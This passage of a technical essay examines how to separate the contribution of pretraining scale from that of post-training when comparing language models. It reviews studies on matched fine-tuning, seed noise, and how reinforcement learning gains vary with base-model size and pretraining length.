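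The high correlation doesn't show how much of the later performance comes from the base model. The instruction-tuned versions were apparently the developers' own releases, made with different post-training recipes. A company that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too, so RuDE scores could predict the later scores partly because they reflect which companies are stronger. The models also ranged from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and a high correlation is easier to get across such a wide range than among closely matched models. A score of 41.4 is also odd, because guessing would give 50. Some small models may have struggled with the format, which would be a milder form of the floor effect.

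Li and colleagues ran a more controlled check of RuDE's predictions by giving three base models the same reinforcement learning on medical questions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ranked first, the small Qwen3 second and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 last, as predicted. With only three models, a random guess at the order would be right one time in six.

### Instruction data inside base models

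Testing base models doesn't fully remove the confound, because many were already trained on instruction data during mid-training. Developers now also add records of agents performing tasks. In the last stage of 801-30B-A3B's pretraining, such records made up 15 percent of the data, and another 11 percent targeted particular abilities, including following instructions.

Qin and colleagues' own model suggests how large the effect can be. It solved 10.2 percent of the software problems after the second stage of training, which included instruction data but no agent records, and 27.3 percent after the third, which introduced agent records. The third stage also extended the amount of text the model could handle at once, so the agent records may not account for all 17 points. Still, two developers could pretrain equally large models with the same compute and get very different base scores because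 only one added agent data.

That makes it hard to interpret the gap between, for example, Qwen3 30B-A3B, which solved 7.4 percent of tasks, and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which solved 34.2 percent. The newer base may have had more pretraining, better data or more practice at agent tasks. *No Second Run* also warns that adding fine-tuning data too early can raise a base model's scores but reduce what it later gains from post-training. A heavily mid-trained base could therefore look more promising than it is.

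Testing checkpoints from before mid-training would avoid much of this, and it seems feasible. After the first training stage of Qin and colleagues' model, before any instruction data, the harness could already parse 89 percent of the model's turns, and 80 percent of its tool calls were valid. But Allen-Zhu, who found that none of the 64 models could reliably answer a simple two-step question about a few short sentences, recommends including reasoning examples from early in pretraining. If developers follow that advice, even early checkpoints will have been trained on material that used to be part of post-training.

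Outsiders also need access to the base models. Wang and colleagues could not test those of the largest Qwen3.5 models because Alibaba had not released them. They say Gemma 4's base models were also unreleased, although Qin and colleagues and *No Second Run* each tested one. Developers of the leading closed models rarely release their base models. OpenAI has published GPT-4.5's loss but not its base model, so outsiders can't run that model on SWE-bench Verified or compare it with GPT-4o's base model on the same problems.

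## Giving every base model the same post-training

A base model's score depends partly on how well the prompt suits it and on how much instruction data its developer mixed into pretraining. Researchers can get around both problems by post-training several base models themselves with the same recipe and comparing the results. In the invented example, they would train the large base model with the new recipe to fill the empty cell in the table.

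As with tests of base models, most of the evidence comes from open models. Researchers also have to choose among at least four meanings of "the same post-training", and their choice can change which of two base models ranks higher.

### Four meanings of matched post-training

The most literal approach is to give every base the same data. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this for a family of open reasoning models from Nous Research, described in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*. They trained bases with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters on 56 billion tokens each, about three passes through one dataset. Compute differed widely, with the three runs taking 4,454, 12,864 and 71,616 hours of chip time.

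A same-compute rule would instead give every base model an equal compute budget. If the 405-billion-parameter model had received only the 4,454 hours that the smallest model used, it would have processed about 3.5 billion tokens, a sixteenth of the data. With equal FLOP rather than equal hours, it would have processed only about 1.9 billion tokens, because it has 29 times as many parameters as the smallest model.

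Researchers can also equalize tuning effort by trying the same number of settings on every base model and keeping each one's best result. They often vary the learning rate, because a rate that works for a small model can be too high for a large one. For Hermes 4, the learning rate was 0.00005 for the smallest model and a tenth of that for the largest. So models can have different settings even when people would ordinarily say they had the same recipe.

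In the most demanding comparison, developers adapt the post-training recipe to each base model until further work no longer helps, then compare the resulting models.

Suppose that the large base in the invented example has three times as many parameters as the small one, and that the developer worked out the new recipe on the small one. The scores might then be:

| What is matched | Small base | Large base |
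|---|---|---|
| Data and settings | 65 | 66 |
| Compute | 65 | 62 |
| Tuning effort | 65 | 70 |
| Nothing: each base has its own best recipe | 67 | 73 |

When both bases are post-trained with the same data and settings, the large base gains little because the learning rate is wrong for it. When they get the same compute, the large base is also trained on only a third of the examples and scores lower than the small base. Trying several learning rates on both helps only the large base, since the developer had already found a good one for the small base. Using a separate recipe designed for each base improves both scores.

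The best way to measure what pretraining scale contributes is to compare the highest score each base model can reach after post-training, because that score reflects what the base makes possible. Nobody can be sure of having reached it, so the practical substitute is to put equal effort into tuning each model. Equal post-training compute is the right comparison for a developer who has a fixed post-training budget and must choose which base to start from. Using the small base's settings for every model is convenient, but it repeats, in a milder form, the original error of comparing models whose post-training differs in quality.

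### Preparing every model for the same test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, applied the same-data approach to 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They asked why newer models beat older ones pretrained with as much compute. One possible reason was that newer models had been trained more on the kind of task in the test. Some developers had put instruction data into pretraining, and others had chosen the pretraining data mixture that gave the best benchmark scores. Neither practice leaks the test questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider either one cheating.

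They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023 and fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is pretraining compute and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. α is the benefit of compute above *c*ₑ, a threshold on the logarithmic scale below which more compute doesn't help. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal compute. The residual is ε.

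They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and fitted the equation again. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, they used about 600,000 worked examples. Each model went through the data three times, which took very little compute compared with pretraining.

As a check, they also deliberately introduced the suspected cause. They fine-tuned copies of the larger old models and compared them with the originals, then fine-tuned both groups further. The table gives the copies' average lead over the originals in percentage points.

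| Comparison | Test | Lead before equal fine-tuning | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer models over older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned copies over the originals | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned copies over the originals | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Equal fine-tuning removed about 93 percent of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 97 percent on GSM8K, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from it, as one would expect if the newer ones had already received similar training. The check shows that such training can produce a lead of about the observed size, and that equal fine-tuning can remove it.

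The newer models' lead depended heavily on the format of the questions. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability of each possible answer, without showing the model a list of options, the lead nearly disappeared even without fine-tuning. On two other tests that are normally scored this way, newer models had almost no lead, but they led by 11 to 12 points once the questions listed the options. Newer models were therefore mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily know more.

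#### A false plateau in Pythia

The experiment also showed the kind of error this matching is meant to prevent. Pythia is a family of open research models whose pretraining data probably contained little that resembled the tests. Before fine-tuning, every Pythia model did no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, so the larger models seemed to have gained nothing from their extra compute. After equal fine-tuning, Pythia's scores rose with compute in much the same way as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, two families that had looked far better. Someone who saw only the original scores could have wrongly concluded that Pythia had reached a plateau.

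More generally, the extra training made the effect of scale easier to see. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP before training on 64,000 examples and at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP afterward, about 23 times less compute. A linear fit of accuracy against the logarithm of compute explained 63 percent of the variation before this training and 95 percent after it.

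If the goal is to choose a base model to use as it is, equal fine-tuning is unfair to newer models because it removes their real advantage in answering questions. But any developer can easily add this skill, so a lead that depends on it is weak evidence of the value of pretraining. Models with more pretraining compute still did better after equal fine-tuning.

The result should also make us cautious about the estimate by Mertens and colleagues that models released in early 2025 needed about 7.5 times less compute than those from late 2022. Their test was MMLU-Pro, so part of the apparent gain in efficiency may have come from better preparation for multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results on MMLU-Pro and four other hard benchmarks, and among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. But practice for one kind of test is much narrower than the post-training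 that companies give their products, and the experiment predates reasoning models.

### Do different tests then agree?

If equal preparation reveals something general about a base model, models should rank similarly across tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, checked this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, using that benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 models. For each one they tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, so they matched tuning effort as well as data.

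They compared rankings with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 1 means that two benchmarks rank all the models identically, and 0 means that they agree on the order of as many pairs of models as they disagree on. The average rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on 76 percent of pairs of models without fine-tuning and 88 percent with it, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

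In one of Zhang and colleagues' question-answering rankings, the base model Gemma-2-9B came 1st and its instruction-tuned version 17th. After both received the same fine-tuning, they came 1st and 2nd. Qwen2.5-14B and its instruction-tuned version went from 2nd and 24th to 3rd and 4th. The two models in each pair had the same pretraining, so a difference in pretraining scale can't explain the original gap between them.

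The average agreement between log-perplexity and the benchmark rankings also rose, from 0.48 before fine-tuning to 0.74 after. Zhang and colleagues measured log-perplexity in bits per byte on encyclopedia articles, technical questions and scientific papers from 2025, which were too recent for any of the models to have trained on. A base model's perplexity before fine-tuning predicted its benchmark ranking after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51, which is a good reason to measure loss before post-training begins.

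This somewhat supports OpenAI's use of loss to judge its base models. A base model with a lower loss probably has more potential, even if a finished model with a higher loss currently scores better. It is uncertain how far this holds for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's test text is all code and the largest model that Zhang and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues looked for underlying factors behind the differences across the whole table of scores. A single factor accounted for 70 percent of the variation before fine-tuning and 86 percent after, and models with more pretraining compute tended to score higher on it. Among Qwen models alone, the figure rose to 93 percent.

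The agreement may be somewhat higher than it would be for models that people find hard to choose between. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test will rank the largest above the smallest. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and Zhang and colleagues left out six on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. It would be useful to know how well the rankings agree among large models with similar amounts of compute.

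### One recipe from 8 to 405 billion parameters

Developers of open models have applied fuller post-training recipes to larger bases. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tülu 3 in November 2024 and then extended the recipe to Llama 3.1 405B, as Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) describes. The bases with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all belong to the Llama 3.1 family, so comparing them is a better test of size than comparing models from several companies.

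Ai2 (2025) reported in its February newsletter that reinforcement learning with checkable answers improved MATH scores more at 405 billion parameters than at 70 or 8 billion. This widened the gap between the sizes, whereas Xiaomi's reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between its Flash and Pro models.

Llama 3.1 405B is also useful because several teams post-trained it. According to Ai2, its version beat both Meta's own instruction-tuned model and Nous Research's Hermes 3 on many benchmarks. All three started from the same pretraining, so the base could do better on those benchmarks than Meta's release did. When many teams post-train the same open base, their highest score is a lower bound on what that base can achieve with the best post-training. Closed models can't be checked this way because only their developers can post-train them.

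Hermes 4 provides a similar test across sizes, but only between its two larger models. The 70- and 405-billion-parameter models both started from Llama 3.1, and comparing them holds the model family and the post-training data constant. The 14-billion-parameter model started from Qwen3, so comparing it with the others also mixes in a different company's pretraining.

The smallest model also had a problem with the shared data. In reasoning mode, it often kept writing until it reached its limit of 40,960 tokens, although its training examples were at most 16,000 tokens long. This happened in 60 percent of attempts on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Teknium and colleagues added a second round of fine-tuning, mainly to teach the model to stop reasoning after 30,000 tokens and give an answer. They took long pieces of the model's own reasoning, inserted the marker that ends it, and trained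 the model to stop there without training it on the reasoning itself.

After the extra round, the smallest model almost never ran out of space, and its LiveCodeBench score rose from 28.6 to 42.5. Its scores on two mathematics competitions and a science test changed by less than three points. The team considered the extra round unnecessary for the two larger models. A strict same-data comparison would have used the score of 28.6, understating the smallest model's potential at programming by about 14 points. The extra round brought the comparison closer to one between base models at their best, even though only one model received it.

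### When a recipe suits one base better

The main objection to matched post-training is that one recipe can suit some bases much better than others, as the Hermes case illustrates. Researchers usually develop a recipe on one base and may then transfer it to another without repeating all the trials, as the Olmo 3 team did.

If *S* is the score of base *b* after recipe *r*, we can write it as

$$S_{b,r} = \mu + \beta_b + \rho_r + \gamma_{b,r}$$

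where μ is the overall average, β the contribution of the base, ρ the general quality of the recipe and γ how well that recipe suits that base. The difference between a large and a small base under the same recipe is then

$$S_{\text{large},r} - S_{\text{small},r} = (\beta_{\text{large}} - \beta_{\text{small}}) + (\gamma_{\text{large},r} - \gamma_{\text{small},r})$$

Using one recipe removes ρ, which caused the reversal in the original example, but it leaves the difference in fit. If the developer designed the recipe around the small base, that difference will probably be negative and make scale look less valuable than it is.

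How well the same post-training suits a base model can depend on what the model has already learned. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, cite earlier work in which further reinforcement learning helped base models considerably but brought no meaningful improvement to models that already had extensive training in mathematical reasoning. Two base models that saw different amounts of mathematical reasoning data in mid-training could also benefit unequally, and the one that gained less might still have the better pretraining.

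Even the choice of examples can have a large effect. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B four times, each time on 1,000 reasoning examples from a different dataset, and the resulting accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points. A dataset may also affect some base models more than others, which would skew a comparison between them, and a researcher who used only one of the four datasets could not tell whether this had happened.

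#### Using several recipes

One remedy is to repeat the comparison with recipes from different sources. Suppose that with a recipe developed on the small base, the small base scores 65 and the large base 66, while with a recipe developed on the large base, they score 61 and 72. The large base leads by one point in the first comparison and by 11 in the second. If the two recipes favor their own bases about equally, averaging the leads cancels this effect and puts the value of scale at about six points. Even without that assumption, the large base wins with the small base's recipe, which is fairly good evidence that it's better. If the small base had won with its own recipe, the researcher would have to say that the result depends on the recipe.

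Putting equal effort into tuning each base model also helps, provided the search covers settings that suit all of them. Trying three learning rates on a large model is little use if all three are too high. Researchers should therefore extend the range whenever a base model does best at one end of it. This takes more compute for larger models, which may explain why the most thorough comparisons have used small ones.

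#### Letting each model learn from its own answers

Wang and Heckel propose a method that almost entirely avoids choosing examples. It first uses reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer to teach the model the format. The model then trains on the benchmark's questions without seeing the correct answers. It writes several answers to each question, and the method rewards those that match the most common one.

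Changing the single starting problem changed the results by less than one point. Because training on the test questions could inflate scores, models were also trained on half of the MATH problems and tested on the other half. Accuracy on the two halves was almost the same, so the models had not merely adapted to particular questions.

Wang and Heckel then compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base with several versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel put all of these models through their own training, most of the gap disappeared, and the base beat some of the fine-tuned versions. Llama models showed a similar pattern. Apparently, the base could quickly learn from its own answers much of what the other teams' fine-tuning had added.

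DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception. Its developer had trained it on the output of a much stronger model, and it kept its lead after all the models received the same further training. So a short round of equal training doesn't reliably equalize finished models, because some post-training adds abilities that the other models won't pick up in that round. To compare pretraining properly, researchers still need to start from the base models.

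The method may also favor stronger base models. If a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and gives its most common wrong answer 25 percent of the time, the most common answer across its attempts will usually be right, and training will make the model more accurate. If the correct answer appears 20 percent of the time and one wrong answer 35 percent, training will usually reinforce the mistake. Wang and Heckel acknowledge that training without correct answers to learn from can fail when a model lacks basic competence, and they added the first step partly to prevent this. A weak base could still benefit less than a strong one, which would exaggerate the difference in potential between them.

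### Noise from random seeds

Two runs of the same recipe on the same base can also give different results, because training starts from a random seed, a number that determines the order of the examples, among other things. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on BERT, an early language model that developers fine-tuned separately for each task. They pretrained ten copies at each of five sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times per task, for a total of 50 models per size and task.

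On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the fine-tuning seed altered 7.2 percent of the smallest model's answers and 8.6 percent of the largest model's. Most of these changes canceled out, so overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points across seeds. The largest model beat the next largest by about 2.5 points, so a single run of each would almost certainly have ranked them correctly.

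Modern comparisons often use much shorter tests. If a new seed changes whether the model is right on a fraction *d* of *n* questions, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

With *d* at 8 percent and 10,000 questions, this is 0.28 points, in line with what Zhong and colleagues observed. With 500 questions it's 1.3 points, and with 30, the length of the AIME mathematics competition that developers often use to test reasoning models, it's 5.2 points. Models that write long answers probably vary more than BERT did, so a lead of a few points on a 30-question test means little unless the researcher has repeated the post-training or averaged the results over many tests.

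Zhong and colleagues also used their repeated runs to look for questions that larger models answered worse. The largest BERT was about 10 points more accurate overall than the smallest, but it did worse on at least 4 percent of the questions, even after they allowed for random variation. Some of those questions had wrong or debatable answers in the test, but others had correct ones. We should therefore expect a larger model to fail on a few questions that a smaller one gets right, even when scale has helped a great deal.

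## How pretraining scale changes what post-training can add

Matched post-training measures the value of scale under one recipe, and a different recipe may give a different value. In the invented example, nobody had trained the large base with the new recipe. Suppose that a developer now does so and the model scores 76:

| | Small base | Large base | Value of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 54 | 62 | 8 |
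| New recipe | 65 | 76 | 11 |
| Value of the new recipe | 11 | 14 | |

Scale is worth 8 points under the old recipe and 11 under the new one, so there is no single effect of scale to report. Statisticians call the difference an interaction:

$$I = \big[S(\text{large, new}) - S(\text{small, new})\big] - \big[S(\text{large, old}) - S(\text{small, old})\big] = 11 - 8 = 3$$

If *I* is zero, the effects of scale and recipe add. If it's positive, better post-training helps more when the base model has had more pretraining, so a comparison that gives both bases the same outdated recipe will understate the benefit of scale under current recipes. If it's negative, the new recipe partly substitutes for scale.

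Some developers have bet that larger pretrained models gain more from post-training. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the whole reason for scaling models up was that smaller ones weren't smart enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### One recipe on successive checkpoints

*How2Everything* gave checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B the same supervised fine-tuning, then the same reinforcement learning on how-to procedures. Supervised fine-tuning added between 3.39 and 5.36 points at every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.56 points to the checkpoint 10 percent of the way through pretraining and 20.33 points to the final one.

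The model's size stayed the same, so training on ten times the tokens took ten times the pretraining compute. Post-training widened the gap between the early and late checkpoints by roughly 15 to 19 points. Someone who had tried reinforcement learning only on the early checkpoint would have concluded that it added little.

Part of the widening may come from the scoring, which counts a procedure as correct only if it has no critical failures. If a model gets each step of an eight-step procedure right 60 percent of the time, it gets the whole procedure right 1.7 percent of the time. At 70 percent per step, it gets 5.8 percent. Going from 80 to 90 percent per step raises the score from 17 to 43 percent. The same ten-point improvement per step therefore adds 4 points to the weak model's score and 26 to the strong model's. Users need whole procedures, so the larger gain is real, but it doesn't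 prove that the later checkpoint learned more from each example.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a general rule by varying both model size and training length. They used chess, where small models play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

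Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, a base model's loss predicted how well it would solve puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. For each base, the score *R* rose by a roughly constant amount with every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute *C*:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

The slope *B* was steeper for models that had seen more pretraining tokens. If *B* is 5 points for one base model and 8 for another, the gap between them widens by 3 points with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The apparent benefit of pretraining therefore depends on how long the reinforcement learning lasted. The straight line describes only the early part of the curve, before scores level off, so it can't show whether the gap keeps widening.

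Shen and colleagues also found that the best division of a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning changed as the budget grew. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent. A stronger base was worth more than extra reinforcement learning at small budgets, but the advantage shifted toward reinforcement learning as budgets grew. These results come from chess and might not carry over to language, but in a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text, the checkpoints with more pretraining also scored higher and improved faster.

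### Does a larger model gain more?

Longer pretraining and a larger model are different ways to spend compute, and the evidence on size is more mixed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* ran the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes and fitted

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where *L* is the share of problems a model gets wrong, *N* its number of parameters and *E* a constant for each size. The slope *k* rises with size toward a limit, *K*max, and reaches half of it at size *N*₀. With one set of fitted values for the base models, 0.135 for the limit and 13.1 billion parameters for *N*₀, ten times the reinforcement learning compute removes about 10 percent of errors at 7 billion parameters, 20 percent at 32 billion and 23 percent at 72 billion.

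A second formula in the same work estimates the most that reinforcement learning could add at each size, using only the first 30 percent of training:

| Qwen2.5 base | Final score | Estimated maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 18.2 | 7.3 |
| 7 billion | 33.8 | 18.8 |
| 14 billion | 45.0 | 25.2 |
| 32 billion | 54.0 | 32.8 |
| 72 billion | 60.7 | 30.8 |

By this estimate, the gain from post-training rises strongly with model size up to 32 billion parameters, then stops rising. The largest model still scores highest because it starts from a better base. Every size used the same learning rate, which may have suited the largest model less well and made the levelling off look sharper than it is. The training covered only mathematics and barely improved scores in programming or science.

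Llama 3 models followed the same kind of curve, but with a lower ceiling. The 70-billion-parameter Llama reached about 50 percent on the held-out problems, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen reached about 59 percent. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model performs after reinforcement learning.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran reinforcement learning for much longer, up to 100,000 hours of chip time, and fitted an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

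$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the score at the start, *A* the ceiling, *C*mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* the steepness. The ceiling was 61 percent of held-out mathematics problems for a model with 8 billion parameters and 71 percent for Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters and many more in total. Scout exceeded the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

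A short run would have favored the smaller model. The 8-billion-parameter model reached half its eventual gain after about 2,500 hours, and Scout after about 4,200. At 2,000 hours, the smaller model had made 39 percent of its eventual gain and Scout 22 percent, according to the fitted curves. So researchers who give two base models the same short reinforcement learning run may stop while the larger one has more left to gain.

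The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about scale. First, the models differ in architecture and probably in pretraining data. Meta also described a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, as a teacher for its smaller Llama 4 models, so Scout's ceiling may partly reflect Behemoth's pretraining. Second, changing the recipe moved the ceiling about as much as changing the base model did. A larger batch raised the smaller model's ceiling from 61 to 64.5 percent, and in an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent.

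In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence against a simple rule linking pretraining scale to post-training gains. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens, then ran reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. The larger model scored higher before and after, but it gained no more than the smaller one. In a third run, they added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining, and it then gained substantially more from reinforcement learning.

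The larger model took about four times as much pretraining compute as the original, while the run with extra data took only 1.2 times as much. Yet for this skill, adding a little of the right data increased the benefit of reinforcement learning more than using a much larger model did. Four billion parameters and 50 billion tokens are small by current standards, so the result doesn't contradict the Qwen2.5 curves, but it does show that pretraining compute alone doesn't determine how much a base model gains from a given post-training recipe.

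### Why the gain can rise and then fall

The way reinforcement learning works explains much of this disagreement. Because GRPO scores each answer against the others to the same problem, the model learns nothing when all of them are right or all are wrong. When a model solves a problem with probability *p* and writes *K* answers, the chance of getting a useful mixture is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

With 16 answers per problem, the number Khatri and colleagues used, a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts gives a useful mixture of right and wrong answers only 1.6 percent of the time. The chance rises to 15 percent if the model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, and to 81 percent at one in ten. It falls back to 15 percent at 99 in a hundred, when the model has almost nothing left to gain on that problem.

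More pretraining should therefore make reinforcement learning more productive while a skill is rare, and less necessary once the skill is reliable. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found the second effect by varying how many hard problems a model saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on still harder problems by more than 22 points when that exposure was limited. It added only a little when the exposure was fuller, although the final scores were higher.

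A smaller gain from post-training can thus indicate a better base model. Xiaomi's larger model, Pro, gained less from reinforcement learning than Flash did, but started almost ten points higher. In Ai2's Tülu 3 work, the largest model gained the most. Both results make sense if the tests were at different points on the curve, though differences in the recipes could also explain them.

Reinforcement learning may do nothing for a model that has had very little pretraining. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports that in toy tasks such as multiplication, a model can't benefit if post-training starts too early. Some of the apparent failures were measurement errors, though. A few early checkpoints had learned to give the right answer but kept writing until they reached the length limit, so the test marked them wrong.

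Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could raise their small model's score on grade-school word problems from about 2 to 18 percent after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. However, the 18 percent figure includes only runs that improved, and runs with some random seeds did not.

Small differences between base models may also persist through post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to a model with extra mid-training and to one without. The model with extra mid-training led by 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified at the start and 2.6 at the end. The run had only 20 steps and one seed, too little to show whether extra mid-training would eventually increase the gain from reinforcement learning.

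### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

More pretraining can also lower a model's score after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, though, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 percent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on a test of instruction following, and about 2 percent lower on a set of science questions. It performed at about the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

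Springer and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged three fine-tuning runs, so a badly chosen rate doesn't explain the result. But all the checkpoints came from one pretraining run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones differed in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens. To remove that difference, the team pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the pretraining learning rate to zero in every run.

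Adding a fixed amount of random noise to the finished models' parameters did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. As the number of pretraining tokens increased, the loss on ordinary web text after fine-tuning fell and then rose, because the extra damage eventually outweighed the improvement from more pretraining.

A simplified mathematical model suggests why. A network with two linear layers learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. If σₙ is the strength of the *n*th pattern, *d* the width of the network and γ the size of the noise, learning that pattern changes the loss after noise by at least

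$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

This is positive when σₙ is below 2*d*γ². A weak pattern then helps the undisturbed network less than it harms the network when someone disturbs the parameters.

Tuning the fine-tuning learning rate reduced the harm from very long pretraining in the small models but didn't always remove it. Task loss still got worse on two of the six fine-tuning tasks, and loss on web text got worse on four. A lower learning rate would protect more of what the model already knew, but it could stop the model from learning the new task well. Comparing checkpoints with the same fine-tuning settings would exaggerate the harm if the later ones needed a lower rate.

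This is an exception to the rule that more pretraining helps, but it applies to adding tokens while keeping the model the same size. The Chinchilla paper recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-1B at 3 trillion tokens had roughly 150 times that ratio. Springer and colleagues found no such decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens. The decline appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2.5 trillion tokens, so if it depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model might not show it until about 17 trillion. Plateau claims are usually about larger models, and making a model larger lowers the ratio unless the developer increases the number of tokens just as fast.

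The type of post-training probably matters too. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning lowered average scores across six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Springer and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which produced the growing gains in *How2Everything*.

### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base?

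In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning does little more than make a model more reliable at what its base already does occasionally. If they are right, pretraining sets the limit on the finished model. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of the evidence, base models match or beat their reinforcement-trained versions in pass@k when *k* is large.

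A hypothetical case with two problems shows how that can happen. The base model solves the first problem in 10 percent of attempts and the second in 1 percent. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90 percent and never solves the second, so its pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92 percent chance of solving the second. Its pass@256 is therefore about 96 percent, compared with 50 percent for the trained model. Training has sharpened the model, making the solutions it already found most often more frequent at the expense of rarer ones.

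One reply is that the reinforcement learning did not run long enough. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Another reply, which Shen and colleagues attribute to Yuan and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning combines skills from pretraining into new ones.

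Bansal and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning, rather than the reinforcement learning that follows it, narrows the range of answers a model will try. When they first fine-tuned a base model on one worked solution per problem, reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, as Yue and colleagues would expect. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, both rose. However, they used small models and stopped at 32 attempts, so their experiment doesn't rule out that the base model would catch up given several hundred.

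Shen and colleagues found that, on easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Pass@16 stayed almost flat during reinforcement learning for the larger models, and more pretraining often raised it more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning.

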